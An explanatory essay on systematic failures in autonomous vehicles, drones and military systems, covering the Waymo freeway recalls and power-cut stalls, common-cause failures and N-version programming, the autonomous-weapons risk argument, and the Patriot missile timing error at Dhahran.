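# Systematic failures in autonomous robots and military systems, and how testing addresses them

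## What is a systematic failure, and why does a machine that never tires still repeat one?

A systematic failure is caused by the way people designed, built or instructed a machine, so it recurs whenever the conditions that triggered it do. Safety engineers use the term to distinguish these failures from those of parts that wear out or break. The distinction is important for driverless cars, drones, uncrewed boats and air-defence systems because they are controlled mostly by software, which does not wear out and which the manufacturer copies into every unit.

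Unlike a machine's systematic failures, human failures vary with the person and the time of day. A driver at the end of a night shift may miss a red light that she would have noticed at noon, and the driver behind her may notice it. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation* (Chua, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) analysed reaction tests from 160 healthy young adults kept awake in a laboratory for at least 24 hours. It counted a lapse whenever someone took more than half a second to press a button. Over the sleepless night, the worst quarter of the group averaged between 30.6 and 52.8 lapses per ten-minute test, and the best quarter between 0 and 13.6. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* found that a night without sleep roughly doubled the odds of a lapse and made reaction times more uneven, most of all in the afternoon.

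Even a well-rested sentry can start to miss things. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional signals detect fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the same decline through some 75 years of later experiments. A break or a telephone call restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

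If a software fault makes a driving system misread a certain junction, the system will misread it every time, day or night, even though it never tires. The same fault can also affect many machines at once. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a flaw in one weapon's software is probably in every identical weapon too, whereas thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

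### Faults, failures and spare parts

A failure is an event: the machine does not do what someone needs of it. Engineers judge that against a stated requirement. If a shutdown valve has to close within 15 seconds and takes 16, it has failed, to borrow an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of university lecture slides. A fault, as software engineers use the word, is the defect behind the event. It can sit in a machine's specification, code, training data or hardware for years before anything happens. (Hardware reliability texts, Lundteigen and Rausand's among them, often use "fault" for the state of a machine after it has failed, which makes the two literatures awkward to read side by side.)

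The standard definitions of the two kinds of failure come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electrical and programmable systems. Ladkin (2018) quotes them in full in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. Every failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure is systematic.

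When a bearing in a drone's motor wears out, a new bearing restores the drone. Engineers know fairly well from experience how many bearings will fail per thousand hours, though not which ones or when, so they keep spares, replace bearings early or fit an extra motor. But if the flight software mishandles a particular position on the map, replacing the flight computer won't help, because the technician will load the same software onto the new one and the drone will fail at the same place.

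Something similar happened to the F-22 fighter. Scharre, citing a retired Air Force general's television remarks, writes that eight of the jets lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. New computers running the same code would have failed in the same way.

Because systematic failures are repeatable, an engineer can induce one by simulating its cause, as a note in IEC 61508 points out. An engineer who suspects a date-line fault can test for it on a bench by feeding the computer the relevant positions, but it is difficult to suspect such a fault in the first place.

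The definitions don't fit every case clearly. In the same *Systematic and random error in systems* discussion, Morgan (2018) objected that stray photons can flip a bit in memory, which is physically random but hardly what anyone means by degradation. Under a literal reading of the standard, the flipped bit would be a systematic failure, which seems wrong. Morgan also asked how documentation could eliminate a failure, which is easier to answer. If a manual tells technicians to mount a sensor facing the wrong way, every technician who follows it will produce the same failure, and correcting the manual removes the cause.

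The example also shows that people can fail systematically. The classification Lundteigen and Rausand take from the technical report ISO/TR 12489 lists lack of training, poor ergonomics and errors in procedures as systematic human causes. Scharre's point about human diversity holds for inattention and judgement, but it is weaker for a battalion that learned its drill from one mistaken manual.

### Why a fixed fault looks like bad luck

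In use, systematic failures usually look like accidents, even though the fault is always there and always has the same effect. Lundteigen and Rausand, again adapting ISO/TR 12489, explain this with a simple model. Someone makes a mistake at some stage of the machine's life, and the mistake stays in the machine, often undiscovered. It causes a failure only when a condition arises that can trigger it, and the timing of that condition varies.

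A small invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a driverless car has a fault in the way it handles one unusual road layout, say a lane that splits around a tram stop. It fails every time it meets that layout, and it never fails anywhere else. On average it meets the layout once in 10,000 trips. If each trip is independent of the last, the chance of getting through *n* trips without a failure is

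(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 90% for 1,000 trips, 37% for 10,000 and 5% for 30,000. At 20 trips a day, 10,000 trips take 500 days, so more than a third of such cars would run for well over a year without trouble. The owner's log would show long, irregular gaps between failures. From the log alone, nobody could tell this fault from a loose connector that fails on one trip in 10,000.

The two failures respond differently when someone intervenes. If someone drives the car back to the tram stop ten times, it fails all ten times. A new connector fixes the loose connection but not the failure at the tram stop. If the city builds the same layout on a busy commuter route, so that the car meets it once in 100 trips, the failure rate rises a hundredfold even though the car hasn't changed. One correct change to the software permanently eliminates failures from this fault.

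A program is certain to repeat a failure only when the circumstances repeat exactly. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) includes the program's stored values and timing in those circumstances, as well as its inputs. On real roads, a car never passes the same tram stop twice in identical light and traffic. The trigger may be the combination of the tram stop, low sun and a van alongside. A second visit without that combination may well go smoothly, and everyone may then decide that the first failure was a fluke.

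### Can a systematic failure have a probability?

Engineers have argued for decades over whether a probability like "one in 10,000" is legitimate for a systematic failure. Littlewood and Strigini hold that such probabilities are both legitimate and unavoidable. They argue that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure. The sequence of failures a user experiences over time is still uncertain, because nobody knows all the future inputs or all the faults. Anyone who knew which inputs would cause a failure could fix the fault.

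Some industries work this way. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes successful use of statistical methods to assess the software of protection systems at British nuclear power plants. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2013) studied how to include software failures in the risk models of nuclear plants.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the practice because it assumes that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. Suppose a program adds one to a counter on each run, and the counter wraps round to zero after 65,535, which spoils the output. After 65,535 successful runs, a statistician would be very confident that the program will work again, but the next run is certain to fail. Or suppose a program mishandles 29 February. An observer who starts it on 1 March 2016 records 35,040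 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it fails the following day. Daniels and Tudor can also cite DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which does not let engineers assign software a failure rate based on how rigorously it was developed.

IEC 61508 contains both views on whether the rates of systematic failures can be quantified. A note to its definitions says they cannot be quantified accurately, because the events leading to such failures are hard to predict. But an annex to a later part of the standard treats each run of a program as a trial with a fixed chance of success, the assumption that Daniels and Tudor criticize.

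The two sides of this argument disagree less than its tone suggests. In a mailing-list exchange titled *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Bev Littlewood and one of his critics agreed that the environment is random and the software is not. The remaining questions are whether anyone can learn how often the triggers occur and whether that frequency will stay constant. The tram-stop figure of one in 10,000 is valid, but it describes the car and the city's roads together and no longer applies when either changes.

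Leaving systematic failures out of failure rates can also mislead users. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that manufacturers' published rates cover mainly random hardware failures, while users experience both random and systematic failures, and that failure rates in operation are often higher than the manufacturers suggest.

For weapons, those who doubt that systematic failures can be given probabilities have the stronger argument. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, writes only about hardware and accepts that many systematic failures appear at random times because their triggers do. But he argues that probability cannot describe some influences at all, such as a hacker attacking a system. Similarly, an enemy who discovers what triggers a weapon's failure will trigger it deliberately rather than wait for it to happen by chance.

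### Checking a machine, and what counts as autonomous

*Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that the system, and the specification itself, meet the real need. A drone that is specified to fly back to its launch point when it loses its radio link, and does so, passes verification. But if it took off from a boat that has since moved, validation should have shown that the specification didn't meet the real need. Ladkin (2008) notes in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* that software verification specialists and telecommunications engineers give the two terms opposite meanings.

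The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, tasks) a system is designed to work in. The *operational profile* is how often each situation occurs in actual use. Two cities can both fall within a car's design domain but have very different profiles, for example because one has far more tram stops. Daniels and Tudor insist that a reliability figure measured under one profile cannot be applied with certainty to another. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after the profile changed from that of Ariane 4.

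"Autonomous" is the most loosely defined of these terms. Scharre calls a system autonomous if it performs a task on its own once someone has activated it, a definition that includes toasters. He observes that people tend to call simple threshold devices such as mines "automatic" and complex rule-based systems "automated", while some reserve "autonomous" for systems that learn. He finds no clear boundaries between these categories. How much control a person keeps is a separate matter. A person may have to approve each action ("in the loop"), may watch and be able to halt the machine ("on the loop"), or may be unable to intervene ("out of the loop").

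The broad sense of "autonomous" is the useful one for systematic failures, because rules and learned behaviour can both carry a fault from one copy of a system to the next. It ranges from air-defence systems that apply written rules to radar tracks to cars that rely on training data to recognise pedestrians. The two ends of this range differ in how far makers can foresee the situations their systems will meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons are not new, and that the urgent change is that machine learning is moving into a wider range of settings than the older, more bounded systems faced.

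### What the absence of fatigue does remove

Tirelessness is still a considerable advantage. Lapses of attention are a common and persistent human failure, and Mackworth's finding that exhortation had no effect suggests that commanders and fleet managers can do little about them by giving orders. A computer applies the same check to a radar return in its tenth hour as in its first minute, and unlike a person, it does not slow down after a night without sleep. A fleet also has nothing like the spread that Chua and colleagues found between their best and worst quarters, so passengers need not worry about which driver they get. Because the machines in a fleet are the same, they share faults, but a repair can also be applied to all of them, whereas retraining a driver improves only that driver.

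The sleep studies measure button presses in a laboratory, so they are only indirect evidence about crashes or mistaken shots. Cameras and motors still degrade, so machines still have random hardware failures. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that machines may reduce human error but still introduce new kinds of mistakes.

Fatigue can also return through the person supervising the machine. Someone who has to watch a machine for rare failures is doing Mackworth's task. Scharre calls the steering wheel of an autonomous car in dense highway traffic "merely the illusion of control", particularly when the person behind it is not paying attention.

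## What changes when every machine in a fleet carries the same fault?

When every machine in a fleet carries the same fault, failures that would otherwise be scattered can happen close together. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had two such clusters on American freeways in the spring of 2026. It described them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, in the filing that became *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

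On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. On 19 April, the same thing happened five more times in the city. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help its cars notice and respond to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided on a recall. Between 16 and 29 June, it installed new software on every car capable of driverless operation.

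According to Waymo, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards too heavily over staying out of the closed lanes, or both. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one.

Waymo's recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. Its filing describes 13 events and mentions an unspecified number of others, so most of the cars had probably never shown the fault. If 13 brake pumps had failed in a fleet that size, the manufacturer might have looked for a bad batch, but this fault was in the software that every car ran.

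### The same average with much worse bad days

Suppose an operator has *N* machines, each with a probability *p* of failing on a given day. The average number of failures per day is *Np*, whether or not the machines tend to fail together. If they do, the number of failures varies more around that average.

To calculate the spread, count each machine as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each machine on its own contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the correlation between any two machines is *r*, each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs adds *r* times that amount. The total is

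variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

and the standard deviation is its square root. For 1,000 machines with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each day, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 31.6 |

In a fleet of 1,000 machines that averages one failure a day, ten or more machines would fail on only about one day in nine million if the failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, no machine would fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 would fail on the remaining day. An operator who plans for the average would hire the same repair crew in both cases.

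A shared fault makes *r* large only if the machines also meet its trigger at about the same time. Suppose the trigger is present on one day in 100, and on such a day each machine has a one-in-ten chance of meeting it and failing. Each machine's chance of failing on any given day is still one in 1,000, but about 100 machines fail on a trigger day and none on other days, so *r* is just under 0.1. When trigger days are rare, the correlation is roughly the share of the fleet that fails on one of them.

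The invented driverless car from the previous section, which always failed at one kind of tram stop, would not worry a fleet manager much. Every car in the fleet would have the fault, but the cars would reach such stops at different times on different days, so their failures would be nearly independent. A new set of cones on a busy freeway is worse, because many cars from the same fleet may pass it in one night.

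The correlation between machines' failures is hard to measure in advance. If a fleet has never had a day when conditions triggered the shared fault in many machines at once, the operator's log will contain few failures and no sign that they cluster.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

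Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car sometimes asks a Waymo employee to confirm that it should go. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that requests for confirmation arrived in a "concentrated spike". The staff fell behind, and some of the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

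For example, suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is a little over eight hours of work per hour, which twelve people can handle comfortably. If the cars suddenly ask ten times as often, 10,000 requests arrive in an hour, and the twelve people can answer only 1,440 of them.

City officials told Waymo where its cars were in the way. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), drawing on text messages obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie telling Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a later Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, gives totals from public hearings. Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about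 60 of them by hand. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

None of this required a programming fault. Asking for help is prudent when a car's software cannot decide what to do. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks during early deployment. The checks work well when one traffic light fails but badly when hundreds fail, because all the cars depend on the same group of helpers. Some human drivers no doubt handled the dark signals badly too, but they did not all need confirmation from the same group before crossing.

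The cars also got in each other's way. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. One stopped car can cause another to stop, which makes the failures more correlated. Freeing them may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios, and a car without a connection cannot reach the remote staff, however many are on duty.

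Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis will behave properly in an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Her proposal addresses the staff shortage more directly, though a backup centre that relied on the same phone network would also be vulnerable to a network failure.

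### Why a second computer with the same software helps so little

Engineers usually protect a machine against random hardware failures by fitting more than one of the same part. Each path that can do the job by itself is a *channel*. If each of two channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several units or channels from one shared cause, such as a flood that reaches both pumps or a technician who miscalibrates both sensors. Identical software is a particularly strong shared cause. If two flight computers run the same program on the same sensor readings, a fault that produces a wrong answer in one will produce the same wrong answer in the other, and a device that compares their answers will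 detect no difference. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight in 1996, the main navigation unit and its backup ran the same software and shut down for the same reason within a fraction of a second of each other.

A second copy of the software, running on another computer, can protect against faults that depend on exact timing or on leftover values in memory. Those conditions may differ between the two computers, so one copy may keep working after the other has crashed. But the second copy gives no protection against a fault that depends only on the inputs both copies share.

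Nuclear engineers have used a simple calculation for common-cause failures, the *beta-factor model*, since the 1970s. It divides each channel's failures into a fraction β that strikes all the channels together and a remainder that strikes each one separately. With a failure probability of 0.0001 per channel and 5% of failures shared, the calculation for two channels goes as follows:

- Both fail separately: (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000000009
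- Both fail from a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005
- Total: about 0.000005, or one in 200,000

This failure probability is 500 times the one in 100 million that independence would give, and almost all of it comes from the 5% of failures that the channels share. The second channel makes the system 20 times safer instead of 10,000 times. A third identical channel would add almost no safety, because a shared cause would disable it too. For a software fault that depends only on inputs common to both channels, β is 1 and the second channel adds no protection.

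The model's weak point is the value of β. Shared failures are rare, so engineers seldom have enough data to estimate β and often choose it using checklists and judgement. In this example, cutting β from 5% to 1% would reduce the risk nearly fivefold, so separating the channels would help far more than adding another.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

If copies of a program share its faults, an obvious response is to have several teams write the program separately and choose each output by a vote among the versions. Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed this idea, called *N-version programming*, starting in the 1970s. Its supporters hoped that teams who did not talk to each other would make different mistakes.

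John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million further test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

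Most of the versions were very good. On average, a version failed on about 700 of the million cases, and several never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of those cases, eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with high statistical confidence.

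A companion study examined the effect of majority voting. Averaged over all possible groups of three versions, a majority failed on about 37 cases per million, 19 times fewer than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, a majority would have failed on about 1.5 cases per million, nearly 480 times fewer than a single version. Separate authorship therefore helped considerably, but an engineer who had multiplied the probabilities would have overstated the benefit by a factor of about 25.

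Avižienis and his colleagues, who had invested in the method, objected that the problem was small and left little room for different solutions, and that the development and testing fell short of industrial practice. They thought better discipline would have removed many of the common faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested whether failures were independent and had never claimed that several versions were useless. They were right on the narrow question of independence. A single careful counterexample is enough to stop people from assuming it, and anyone who relies on it in a calculation has to show it. The objection about scale is still fair when someone applies the factor of 19 to a flight-control system.

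Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why separate teams might fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. Two teams that work entirely separately both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

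When separate teams write programs for the same task, the chance that two programs fail on the same input is the square of the average failure rate, which is what independence would predict, plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose one team in ten gets each of the hardest 1% of inputs wrong, and no team gets the rest wrong. Each program then fails on an average of one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence would predict, because the teams find the same inputs hard even without copying from each other.

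Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use deliberately different methods. If one method works well in the cases where the other tends to fail, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In theory, then, using different methods helps more than using different people. A robotaxi company might detect closed lanes from a map of planned roadworks as well as from cameras, since camera faults and missing map entries have few causes in common. A second camera program from another team would probably have trouble detecting the same half-hidden cones, especially if both teams trained their models on the same images.

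### Are autonomous weapons riskier than soldiers?

Paul Scharre's argument about weapons depends on this kind of correlation, though he makes it without the mathematics. He compares autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without approval for each one, with semi-autonomous weapons, which wait for a person to approve the target.

Scharre begins with the damage a single weapon can do before someone stops it. He compares three anti-radar weapons that could all use the same targeting software, and an error in that software could do more damage in each weapon than in the one before. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it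 ran out of ammunition, because nobody would have to approve each shot.

His next premise is that testing cannot remove every such error. Complex weapons can interact with their surroundings in more ways than anyone can check, so some failures will occur if militaries use the weapons for long enough. He argues that identical weapons probably share any flaw, while soldiers' mistakes vary, so commanders have to add up the damage that all the weapons of that type could do while in operation. He concludes that a fleet of autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe even if each weapon failed less often than one under human control.

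A shared flaw leads to mass failure only if many weapons encounter the condition that triggers it before anyone can intervene. That might be unlikely in peacetime, but in war an enemy who finds the trigger can present it to every weapon in range at once. Scharre lists hacking and the manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the possible causes of failure. I would put more weight on deliberate attacks than on ordinary software errors, because an enemy has a reason to wait until the whole fleet is in the air.

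Even if the argument holds, it doesn't settle which force is safer overall. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day, independently of one another. On average ten of them will do so, and the number will rarely exceed 20. Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 0.1% chance but always fail together. On one day in 1,000 they all attack wrong targets, and on other days none do, which averages one wrong attack a day. Someone who counts every casualty equally should prefer the machines, but someone who fears that 1,000 wrong attacks in one day could start a war or destroy an army's own forces has good reason to prefer the soldiers.

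One reply to Scharre is that soldiers' errors are also correlated, because soldiers share training, orders and equipment. In the example above, a correlation of only 0.01 between soldiers would raise the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10. American Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq in 2003 are a real example. According to Brookings, the army deployed them expecting heavy missile attacks, which meant trusting the system's automatic functions. But in the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriots might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In the F/A-18 case, the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

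The Patriot case weakens Scharre's contrast between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. An operator who approves whatever the computer recommends adds no diversity, so a semi-autonomous weapon with such an operator behaves much like an autonomous one. But the crews' errors were correlated partly because they all relied on the same machine, so the case gives little reason to remove the crews. Human approval protects against mass failure only when the operators have other information and the time to use it.

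Another reply is that a fleet's owner can correct every machine at once. Waymo took two weeks to update its cars in June and kept them off freeways in the meantime. Scharre himself grants that people can correct an autonomous weapon before its next mission.

However, a quickly distributed fix works only as well as the diagnosis behind it. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame despite corrective actions taken after the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo halted freeway service nationwide and filed another recall over closed lanes on 19 November, while the remedy was still in development, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving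 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The cars may have kept part of the old fault or had a different one with the same result.

Waymo could take its cars off the freeway while its engineers looked for the cause, but a commander may be unable to recall a Harpy already in the air. Scharre points out that one reason militaries might want fully autonomous drones is to operate where they expect to have no communications.

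## Which programming faults make autonomous machines fail in the same way each time?

A programming fault is code that does not meet its specification. The faults that recur in robots and weapons are mostly ordinary mistakes that can also occur in office software, where they rarely cause deaths. A calculation loses precision or mixes up units, two tasks run in the wrong order, someone enters a bad setting, a program keeps an old value it should have cleared, or two parts of a machine interpret the same message differently.

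On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

### A tenth of a second in binary

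The Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object that looks like a Scud, the weapons computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks, and then processes only the echoes from that area, called the *range gate*. The computer tracks the object as a Scud if it appears there and otherwise discards it as a false alarm, as it did at Dhahran. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Sağlam, 2016) reports that the operators saw no sign of the Scud, although they were expecting it because a unit further forward had tracked it passing.

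To make its prediction, the computer needs the object's velocity and the time since the radar last detected it. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from start-up as a whole number, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. It begins 0.000110011001100 and continues in the same pattern for ever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it stored 23 digits after the binary point and dropped the rest. The consequences are easy to calculate:

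- Stored value: 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.099999905
- Error per tick of the clock: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Error after 100 hours: about 0.34 seconds

The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO calculates that the range gate had moved 687 metres by then, which implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second for 0.3433 seconds. But GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), which would move the gate 576 metres. The other rows of GAO's table also imply about 2,000 metres per second, so the agency probably used a different speed for the table.

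| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 | 250% |

The discrepancy does not affect GAO's conclusion. Israeli users had reported a 20% shift after eight hours, and the shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 250% after 100 hours at either speed. Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%.

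### How a partial correction made things worse

The rounding error in 0.1 does not explain the failure by itself. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, July 1992) points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since start-up. If the pulses are one second apart and the program shortens both clock readings by the same tiny proportion, the difference between them is wrong by about a millionth of a second, in which time a Scud travels about two millimetres.

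Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, learned that the original software was about 20 years old and that programmers had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one modification added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time, but the programmers did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. As a result, the computer subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it, and the difference contained all the error that had built up since start-up. If the programmers had left the old conversion everywhere, the errors would largely have cancelled out.

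This makes Dhahran an example of a *regression*, a fault that a change introduces or exposes in a system that previously worked correctly. Skeel doesn't name the people he asked. GAO's staff studied the program's instructions, but their report doesn't mention the incomplete correction. Still, Skeel's account fits the evidence better than GAO's. A consistent conversion error would have left the range gate almost exactly centred after eight hours, but the Israelis reported a 20% shift.

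A short test would probably have missed the fault, because the gate moves only seven metres in the first hour, according to GAO's table. The designers had expected the Patriot to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries defended fixed sites and ran for days. The fault was in the code, unlike the main problems in the Patriot's 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft, but it became lethal because the Army changed how it used the system.

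### Two weeks' warning

The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. It confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long, and told them that a software change was on its way.

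Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target and thought the Israeli experience was unusual. They could have estimated the limit from figures they already had, since a gate that moves 20% in eight hours moves 50% in 20 hours. Crews could then have restarted their computers every few hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

Sağlam writes that the cassettes carrying the new software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but did not have the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

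The Army also had little data of its own on how the Patriots performed. The Patriots had no built-in recorders, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders and so could document the shift.

Better tracking might not have saved the barracks, because Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But a battery does not fire at a missile it has discarded as a false alarm.

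### What researchers find in public code

Dhahran is one old case. For a broader picture, researchers have studied the public repositories of open-source robot software, where developers record faults, usually called bugs, and the changes that fixed them.

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 499 faults in two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware. They searched accepted code changes for words such as "fix" and "error", and two researchers analysed each change independently, then settled any differences. They identified 13 kinds of cause, including wrongly implemented algorithms, numerical mistakes, missing checks, misused interfaces, concurrency and configuration. They also identified 20 kinds of symptom, including crashes, sudden stops, failures to stay in lane and turns at the wrong angle. The symptoms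 also include installation errors and mistakes in manuals, so many of the 499 faults could not have hurt anyone on a road.

Tang and colleagues classified 235 faults in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). The largest group, at 31%, involved the interface between the software and particular car models. Another 26% were faults in planning and control. OpenPilot has to work with many manufacturers' cars, so software built for one model would probably have fewer interface faults.

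*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also examined Apollo and Autoware, with a larger sample of 1,331 repairs. Corrections to how data moves through the program recurred across many symptoms. They accounted for 364 (about 15%) of the 2,473 cases in which the study linked a repair to a symptom.

In *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) collected 569 faults from PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source drone autopilots. They judged 168 of these to be specific to drones, because the causes were rare in ordinary software or much more likely in a drone. The other 70% were faults that any large program might have. They sorted the 168 into eight causes: wrong limits on values, misused mathematics, mismatches between hardware and software, and problems with priorities, parameters,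 hardware support, corrections and initialization. The symptoms included drones that flew away or could not take off.

*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* looked at the same two autopilots and found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to software faults. The study then simulated sensor faults and found that the repositories under-reported both how often they occur and how much harm they do. All studies that rely on repositories share this weakness. They count faults that someone noticed, reported and usually repaired, so they miss any that no one has yet triggered or been able to reproduce. They also count each fault once, however many failures it caused.

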